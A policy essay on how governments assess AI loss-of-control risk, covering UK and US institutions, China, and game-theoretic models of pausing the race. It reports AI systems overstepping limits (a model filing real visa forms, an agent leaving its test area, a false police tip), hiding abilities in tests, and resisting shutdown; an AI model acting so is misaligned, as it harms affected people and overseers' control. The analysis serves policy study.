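Likelihood is even harder to estimate. No AI system has ever caused a catastrophe by escaping control, so there is no past frequency to start from. For other risks on the grid that have never occurred, officials can often build an estimate from parts, such as the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody knows what the equivalent parts are for a superintelligence.

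The questions that officials ask about attackers don't help much either. Officials can test what an AI system is able to do and how well defended its likely targets are, but it is unclear what its "intent" would be. The system also differs from a natural hazard such as a flood, because an AI agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it. It may do so without any wish to cause harm, because the barrier is keeping it from completing its task.

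Expert estimates of the risk are too far apart to be useful. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Hansard, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax said that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Baroness Bennett, a Green, cited experts who think that systems built like today's chatbots will never reach human-level intelligence. On the register's scale, the first view could mean a score of four and the second a score of one, but scoring requires a date and neither view included one.

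The scale also gives the same top score for deaths to an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone in Britain. Suppose, for illustration, that the second event had a 0.1% chance of happening over five years. It would get the lowest score for likelihood, but with a population of about 69 million, the expected number of deaths would be 69,000. The same calculation for the pandemic gives between 42,000 and 210,000. A government that took the grid literally could therefore neglect a danger comparable to a pandemic in expected deaths.

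Until recently, the five-year horizon would have excluded superintelligence on most forecasts. Lord Leong, who answered the January debate for the government, said that some experts believe artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in every area) could arrive by 2030, which is within five years of an assessment made in 2026. But a five-year assessment would leave out dangerous systems that were eight years away, even though the safeguards might take eight years to build.

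In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI risk. In autumn 2023 it set up a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the AI Security Institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The department also promotes the British AI industry, which puts it in an awkward position that the health department doesn't face with pandemics.

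A plan is the easiest part to supply because much of it would be useful in any scenario. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study emergencies involving loss of control. According to the Lords Library's summary, RAND's July 2025 report recommended a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for raising the alarm and ways to contain a system quickly. Detection deserves the most attention, because a containment plan is of little use until someone knows there is an incident. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reportedly took a week to realise that an agent had left its test area during the Hugging Face breach.

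### The MI5 warning

In his annual speech on threats on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Most of MI5's work concerns people who mean harm, such as terrorists and foreign spies. McCallum said AI might never "mean" harm, but "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm." He expected MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about these risks already.

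He called himself a tech optimist, said he was not forecasting film plots, and gave no probability or date. The speech is good evidence that MI5 considers loss of control worth some of its time, but weak evidence that MI5 knows something about the danger that AI researchers don't. Campaigners sometimes cite it as if it showed that MI5 had such knowledge.

The speech still gave politicians a respectable source to quote. Fairfax quoted McCallum in the question for the January debate. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent its development on British soil and promote an international agreement against it. Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, asked for the government's risk analysis and its plan for dealing with the risks, which was closer to the official method.

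Leong said the warning was about responsibility, not panic. He described the AI Security Institute's work, said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid AI progress, and warned against both underreacting and "overcorrecting against innovation". He did not offer Foster a scenario, a likelihood or a plan. That might reflect secrecy, or it might equally mean there was no finished analysis to describe, since he also said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five years.

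### What the AI Security Institute contributes

The AI Security Institute gives Britain direct experience of AI systems, which a risk register cannot provide. Some of its staff test models. One team designs ways to keep an untrustworthy system under control, for example by having people check actions that an automatic monitor has flagged, and another funds alignment research. In December 2025 the institute reported that some abilities an AI system would need to evade control were improving.

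Test results can partly make up for the lack of past disasters to study. If a model can't copy itself to another computer in a test, it probably won't do so by accident. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model would try to copy itself outside the laboratory. Models might also hide abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

In a Lords debate in June 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the institute shares its findings with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security organisations, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of those findings. Lord Tarassenko said in the same debate that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, for safety testing. This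 access is a considerable achievement for a country that is not leading in AI.

The institute depends on developers' goodwill for its access and, as a unit of the technology department, on the government's goodwill for its existence. Tarassenko pointed out that a future government could close it overnight, and he proposed a bill to make it an independent body with duties set by Parliament. The government had said in January 2025 that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. In the January 2026 debate, Baroness Harding, a Conservative, raised a different concern, that the institute studies how models behave but nobody is responsible for deciding what they should be allowed to do. Ministers tend to cite the institute's success when peers ask for legislation, but finding a dangerous model is useful only if somebody can act on the finding.

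### The campaign for recognition as a security threat

More than 125 British lawmakers now support a ControlAI campaign, led by Luciana Berger of the House of Lords, that asks the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Recognition would not by itself forbid anything, but it would probably help in practice because a recognised threat is more likely to get a planning scenario, a responsible minister and a budget.

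Berger told Ahmed that success would mean recognition with guardrails in place and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, because the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. Both are ordinary security concerns, but they can conflict, because a government that grants the recognition could spend the money on catching up and postpone the guardrails.

*The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then gather other states behind a global ban. Des Browne, the former Defence Secretary who wrote it, spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament and considers superintelligence a threat on the scale of nuclear war. He says that, unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist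 being switched off. He also argues that testing by the AI Security Institute would not protect Britain if somebody abroad built one.

Browne's experience makes him a good judge of how governments handle catastrophic weapons. It tells him less about how likely superintelligence is, so he relies on the AI scientists who have given warnings. He writes that they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. Many researchers who work on the problem would make the more cautious claim that no method has been shown to work, which is still alarming if companies are about to build such systems.

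### American review of frontier models

The main American body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Its budget is small for the job. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts it at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, but "safety" was dropped from its name in 2025. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well have been right, but the choice of subject suggests that the administration wanted CAISI to focus on competition with China.

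The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the central role in assessment to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

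The order's review of new models is voluntary, although one peer told the Lords in June that the order compelled developers to submit them. The text states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but the institutions it creates as significant. That seems fair, because a later president or Congress could make the review compulsory without having to invent the tests.

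An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Breaking Defense, 2026). David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could comply without delaying new models. The review can therefore help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but its supporters shortened it so that it would not delay the model's release.

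The order also covers only part of the danger. It defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability and sets no test of whether the model stays within its instructions. Hacking would be useful to an AI system that escapes control. But hacking ability doesn't determine whether a model follows its instructions, and a model with modest hacking skills could still deceive its developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

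Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

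The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started the 120-day period for its report, which is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Under the reported charter, the report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards.

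At that meeting, the task force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The third topic is the closest to loss of control. Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which cites an interview with Clayton. Sacks knows the subject and has the president's trust, but he has just campaigned for a shorter review of frontier models, so readers will want to see who else worked on the study.

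The Force has influence but little legal power. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. A working group under Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is to follow up on the White House Accord. The Force's leaders have told AI companies that they will not tolerate late reports of incidents, but no federal law requires companies to report them. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

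Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, points to finance as an example for AI, since regulators there developed risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The comparison is useful for small, frequent failures but less encouraging for catastrophes. Banks had decades of data on losses before 2008, and their models still badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. AI companies have far less data and are trying to anticipate systems that don't exist yet.

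### Incidents without an attacker

On 16 October the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. This definition may be the most useful American contribution to the method. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. An event doesn't count as a control incident if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

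The definition covers cases like one that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Because there was no attacker and hardly any harm, people doing an ordinary security assessment would have had little reason to record the case.

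The guidance also calls for developers to share near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports because crashes are too rare to learn enough from them alone. With enough reports, officials could see which safeguards fail repeatedly and whether the failures are becoming more serious. The reports would also give officials at least part of the frequency data needed for the British method.

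Officials could draw only limited conclusions from incident reports. The number of reported incidents will rise if companies run more agents or look harder for problems, even if each agent is getting safer. Hundreds of stray web forms are also weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do. Hoefer notes that companies may report less candidly if they expect prosecutors and plaintiffs to read the reports. Reports can also come late. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September, and the police didn't hear until early October.

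### China

Chinese official documents explicitly list loss of control over AI as a risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, includes the risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and sets no legal limits, but it shows that Chinese officials can discuss the danger without treating it as a foreign idea.

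More recently the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has called for monitoring of AI behaviour, safety tests and safeguards against loss of control, according to Delo. The regulator and China's economic planning agency have also sent representatives to laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. If limits followed, China would be restricting its leading developers, which American opponents of a pause usually assume it won't do, although discussing limits on release falls short of stopping training.

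China has no central body for AI safety like the British institute. Several ministries and agencies share oversight, and Delo reports that some of them lack technical ability. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that can't require companies to hand over models or internal records. The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the American government does, but it may know less about what their systems can do.

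### Whether security institutions favour racing

A leader deciding whether to pause would want to know how far behind the rival is, whether it would continue, and how dangerous the next models are likely to be. Security institutions can help answer all three questions. They have secret sources on foreign programmes, and the NSA or the AI Security Institute can test a model that outside researchers haven't seen. They also get leaders' attention more easily than most academics do. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of AI companies about their models' security in April 2026, before the release of Mythos.

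Secrecy makes this advice less useful to everyone else. If an agency estimates that China is four months behind, outsiders can't check how it arrived at the number or whether it assumed the worst, as agencies that fear being surprised often do. If the estimate is a few months too short, a pause could look much more dangerous than it is.

Critics of putting security officials in charge worry that people who spend their careers on hostile states may notice the AI risks that involve one, such as stolen models and Chinese cyberattacks, and neglect the risk of losing control of AI itself. The usual response to a rival's technology is to get better technology sooner, which could make loss of control more likely.

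American policy in June supports this worry. Three days after the order on reviewing frontier models, Trump signed a security memorandum that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports. It also ordered them to protect frontier models from foreign theft. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* adds that the memorandum has a classified annex. Congress took a somewhat more balanced approach in the 2026 defence act, which created an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the committee is responsible for policy on both evaluating and adopting advanced AI.

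Clayton's statements only partly fit the criticism. In an interview on 17 October, he discussed AI agents that had compromised websites and said of their developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting. That case involved no foreign rival, so he can recognise a danger that comes from an American company's own system. But incident reporting, unlike a pause, is compatible with racing, and he also wanted a dialogue in which the government is informed at each step while "we're also not holding people back from making these developments".

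The explicit aim of staying ahead comes from Trump, who said the Force would "ensure that America continues to lead the world", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Clayton works within that instruction. His views are also weak evidence of how intelligence officers think, since he is a lawyer and former financial regulator who took over the intelligence post only this year. His emphasis on disclosure and company responsibility sounds more like the approach of the Securities and Exchange Commission than that of the NSA.

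The October guidance is better evidence against the criticism, because the NSA helped write a definition that excludes attackers. Vinh Nguyen, a career official and formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, also argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the United States should lead in identifying safety risks as well as security threats. He thinks industry self-regulation can work if the government is closely involved. Officials like him evidently see the safety risks, but it is less clear that they would recommend slowing AI development to address them.

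People whose job is to prepare for nuclear war have often understood better than most why limits would help, which gives some reason to think that national security institutions might support limits on AI. In 1963 America's most senior military officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Mike Mullen, supported the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In Britain, Browne moved from the defence ministry to work on disarmament.

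The Joint Chiefs attached conditions to their support. In 1963 they wanted the United States to continue underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, and get better at detecting Soviet violations. In the late 1970s they resisted President Carter's attempt to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because they doubted that the United States could detect small ones. Both treaties they accepted also bound the Soviet Union. A security official who applied the same standards to AI could support a joint pause with good verification and still advise the president against pausing alone.

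## When pausing serves a state's own interest

A security official who would join China in a pause but advise against pausing alone is making a judgement about incentives. Analysts can check whether that judgement follows from its assumptions by using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give each state a few options, assign each state a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices, and look for equilibria, the combinations in which neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. The numbers in models of the AI race are mostly invented, but the models still show what a government would have to believe for a pause to be in its own interest.

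### Racing whatever the other does

Most arguments against a pause treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. On this view, the United States can win by carrying on if China stops, and must carry on to avoid losing if China doesn't stop.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes arguments by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", so either side would be tempted to break an agreement. Ash, a commentator, argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't show a way out of this problem. He says a country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked. But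 if the people who fear superintelligence are right, building it is the same act as using it, and a state that has held back can't retaliate afterwards.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. A state losing the race would then have reason to attack before its rival finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if people lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. If trying to win is this dangerous, both states should prefer that nobody builds the system.

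Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. Each therefore prefers to hold back if the other does (10 against 2) and to race if the other races (1 against 0). Holding back together and racing together are both equilibria, and mistrust can keep the states in the worse one. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Which game states face depends on whether a government would rather have the only superintelligence, with all its dangers, or live in a world without one. A leader who wants to dominate other countries, and not merely survive, might well prefer to have the only one.

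In Katzke and Futerman's account, a state may race even when it knows the danger. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it races. It would stop only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%. Because the decision depends on what the United States expects China to do, talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

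A race to build AI turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem once disaster is likely enough. The forum post gives a formula for this threshold, assuming that winning is as good as losing is bad and that nothing changes if nobody builds. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). It is 50% or higher only if disaster is no worse than winning is good, though Ash had claimed that the probability must be well above 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that the winner might shape the whole future, or at least escape death from old age. For a leader who values victory that highly, k is small and the race is a prisoner's dilemma again.

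### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), written for RAND, gives a condition that covers both accounts. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, each loses c.

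Suppose coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and the slower country has a probability x of winning. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust problem, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one in four, the gain is 2, and both countries race if they think c is less than that. The gap between A and B matters as much as the danger does, so if Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead brings little advantage, c doesn't have to be very large for a country to do better by pausing when the other does.

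Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives at random and countries care about what they earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away and each country sticks to one policy, restraint lasts only if careful development earns at least as much as accelerating alone. Companies that hurry to release new models evidently expect it to earn less. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country would respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently, because a country that cheated would then gain for only one round. This threat works only if countries can detect cheating.

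Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is less hopeful about repeating the game. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, as do destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible once he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

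In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a country never gains by going slowly while its rival accelerates. It is still exposed to the harm from its rival's recklessness, and it is less likely to come first. Katzke and Futerman's numbers also imply that a country shouldn't slow down alone, as does the formula in the forum post unless disaster is certain. All three support a joint pause, however.

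### A model in which pausing alone can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a different result. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. However, the paper includes all its formulas, so anyone can check the results.

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. The leader is ahead by Δ, a measure that combines computing power, research progress and national wealth. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, coming second is as good as coming first, and if W is 1, the winner takes everything. Loss of control is worth −C to both states. When W is 1, defeat is worth 0, so if C is 2, the drop from defeat to loss of control is twice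 as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the leading state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds it. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of the lead. This probability is one half at parity and rises with the lead.

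Safety, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, which had more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%. These surveys did not ask about the risk from a state that had raced.

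Racing also makes a state faster, which adds 0.15 to its lead against a pausing rival, the same number as the added risk. The formulas write this boost as B = (1 − s)/σ. Each state has two thresholds for C, one if its rival pauses and one if its rival races. The last two columns of the table give these thresholds for W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85.

| Who decides, and what the rival does | The state pauses if C is at least | At parity | With a lead of 0.2 |
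|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, follower pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.6 | below 0 |
| Leader, follower races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower, leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower, leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 8.9 | 16.4 |

The 1.6 threshold comes from comparing a state's odds if it keeps the pause with its odds if it breaks it. If both states pause at parity, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, which leaves a 70% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Gaining 20 percentage points of safe victory is worth adding 12 points of catastrophe risk only if C is below about 1.6.

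Pausing alone at parity is a much worse trade-off. The state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival keeps racing and usually wins. A government would accept this only if it considered catastrophe almost nine times as bad as victory is good.

A lead of 0.2 changes the leader's incentives. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance of a safe win falls only from 75% to about 62%, while the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%. Pausing is therefore in the leader's interest if C is above about 1.4. The follower has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, and racing against a pausing leader would raise that to 38%, so it joins the pause only if C is above about 3.6.

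### Four outcomes

Both states race when C is low, and both pause when it is high enough. At values in between, the states may face a trust problem, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. Or the leader may pause while the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

At parity, the states have a trust problem at both C = 2 and C = 5, because both values lie between 1.6 and 8.9. When one state leads by 0.2, the leader pauses at either value. The follower races to overtake it at C = 2 but pauses at C = 5. The joint pause at C = 5 doesn't require much trust, because the leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower knows it.

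The formulas also imply that a state slightly ahead may be harder to stop than one that is level or far ahead. At C = 2, the trust problem exists only if the lead is below about 0.03. Between there and about 0.17, both states race, because the follower would cheat on a joint pause and the leader isn't far enough ahead to tolerate a rival that races. Above about 0.17, the leader pauses.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a close race strengthens the case for a truce. They compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, might sensibly run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race. The example above supports both this argument and the usual worry that close rivals are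 the most tempted to cut corners, though the two seem to conflict. A joint pause at parity needs a C of only 1.6, against 3.6 when one state leads by 0.2, but at parity each side must also believe that the other will keep its word. Goldstein and Salib are right that close rivals should want a truce, but it doesn't follow that they will get one.

Nobody can say where the United States and China are on this scale. China's lag, perhaps some months, has no agreed value in units of Δ, and the results are also sensitive to the other settings. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the follower joins a pausing leader at a C of about 1.6, so at C = 2 both states pause instead of the leader alone. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for pausing alone at parity falls from 8.9 to 5.9. The example shows which way each factor pushes, but it can't predict what either government would do.

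### A pause that can still win

In this model, a state that "pauses" develops frontier AI more slowly and with perfect safety, rather than halting. A leader that pauses loses 0.15 of its lead and still has a 62% chance of building superintelligence first. If two states pause together, both keep developing, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely.

Suppose instead that the leader halts completely and the follower carries on until it succeeds. With W = 1, the leader's expected payoff is −0.15C, since it cannot win and the racing follower still causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If the leader also races, its expected payoff is about 0.75 − 0.15C. Racing is better by 0.75 whatever the value of C, so the leader has no reason to halt alone, even if a catastrophe would mean human extinction. A halt could still make sense if it made the follower slower or more careful, but the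 model does not include that effect.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point with a different argument. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. Greater damage raises the prize needed to justify a strike, so fear of retaliation deters attack. In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting does nothing to prevent catastrophe, so D drops out of the calculation and a worse disaster doesn't make a state more willing to wait. This directly challenges Roussel and colleagues, who treat C, the cost of catastrophe, as the crucial variable. Each result follows from its model's assumptions. The cost of catastrophe matters to a state only to the extent that its own restraint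 makes catastrophe less likely. Slowing down meets that condition if the leader still often wins, but stopping altogether may not.

Other assumptions favour the pause. One is that a state that pauses and wins faces no risk of losing control, although nobody has shown that a slower pace would solve the problem completely. Another is that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the loser might go on to build its own and lose control of it. Winning safely would then protect nobody unless the winner could stop the loser.

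The model also has only two players, and each moves once. Roussel and colleagues defend using two players because computing power and talent are concentrated, but they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, as in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. With only one move, a leader cannot pause for six months, watch its rival and resume if the rival comes too close. Such a leader might gain from the extra safety work before it resumed. A single move also leaves out elections, which can make a government value a quick success more than its country should.

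### What could change a government's mind

Governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure C, because someone can be very worried about AI and still think losing to China would be worse. Not all of them point to a lasting change either, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the evidence also comes from the West, although China is the follower that has to be persuaded.

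Even so, this belief about the danger is probably easier to change than anything else in the model. The lead changes slowly because it depends on chips, money and talent. The winner's advantage depends partly on what the rival would do if it won, which a government can't control. But a new incident or test result can change an official's view within weeks. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence, but the researchers cite the Hugging Face breach and other incidents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

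Officials would learn little about C from an incident like that, because they already know that extinction would be terrible. But they can learn how likely a loss of control is, which the model fixes at 15%. With W = 1, whether a state keeps to a joint pause depends on the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 1 + C, the difference in value between a safe win and disaster. If officials at parity doubled their estimate of the chance to 30% and thought racing gained them no more speed than before, the threshold for C would fall from 1.6 to about 0.3. At 5%, it would rise to about 6.8. Tests of whether models obey their limits, and reports of control incidents, could therefore affect a state's decision in much the same way as a change in C.

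Aschenbrenner thinks that a government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would also be convinced of its power, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that evidence will lead to restraint. C is a ratio, so it doesn't change if officials come to see both catastrophe and victory as twice as important. Holding both beliefs might also raise the risk of a preventive war, which Rendall and colleagues think scepticism about superintelligence currently reduces.

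There is a little evidence that beliefs about the prize for winning the AI race influence advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought the breakthrough gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief may have made participants more aggressive, or people who already favoured aggressive policies may have been readier to believe in the advantage.

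A security assessment that only increases fear of AI might therefore not make a pause more attractive. It would have to show that going more slowly would reduce the danger of losing control, and that this danger is large compared with the danger of losing the race. It might also have to persuade the other government. With a lead of 0.2, an American government that put C at 2 would already be willing to pause alone, which in the model means going slowly and safely. More evidence shown only to American officials would change nothing, because the outcome would depend on whether Beijing put C above 3.6. A secret report could therefore help only if Washington were prepared to share it.

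## If a leading state paused alone

Suppose American officials conclude that the danger is serious but fail to convince Beijing. Congress bans the largest training runs anyway, and American companies obey while Chinese companies carry on. Opponents of such a policy say the United States would give up its lead for little benefit.

A lead gives a careful developer time. If American models are six months ahead, a company that finds something alarming in its newest model can take three months to fix it and still be first. It can't do that if the country has used those six months for a general pause. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can give up safety to gain speed. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes only about as much care as its lead allows. So a pause that let a rival catch up would give both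 sides a reason to take less care at a later stage, when mistakes could do more damage.

Shulman has also objected to the timing. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, he said he didn't support a pause then, partly because extra months would be worth much more once AI systems were close to automating AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

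A pause by one state could also leave a less cautious one in the lead, since a government that stops alone presumably takes the danger seriously and whoever carries on may well take it less seriously. Meanwhile, chips would keep accumulating in the country that paused, so its first training runs after the pause could be far larger than its last ones before it, and its developers would have no experience with the models in between.

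This case is strong if the follower keeps advancing at the same speed when the leader stops, but followers rely partly on the leader's work. They read its papers, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' answers, and learn from its products which ideas are worth trying. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy.

### How long the follower would take

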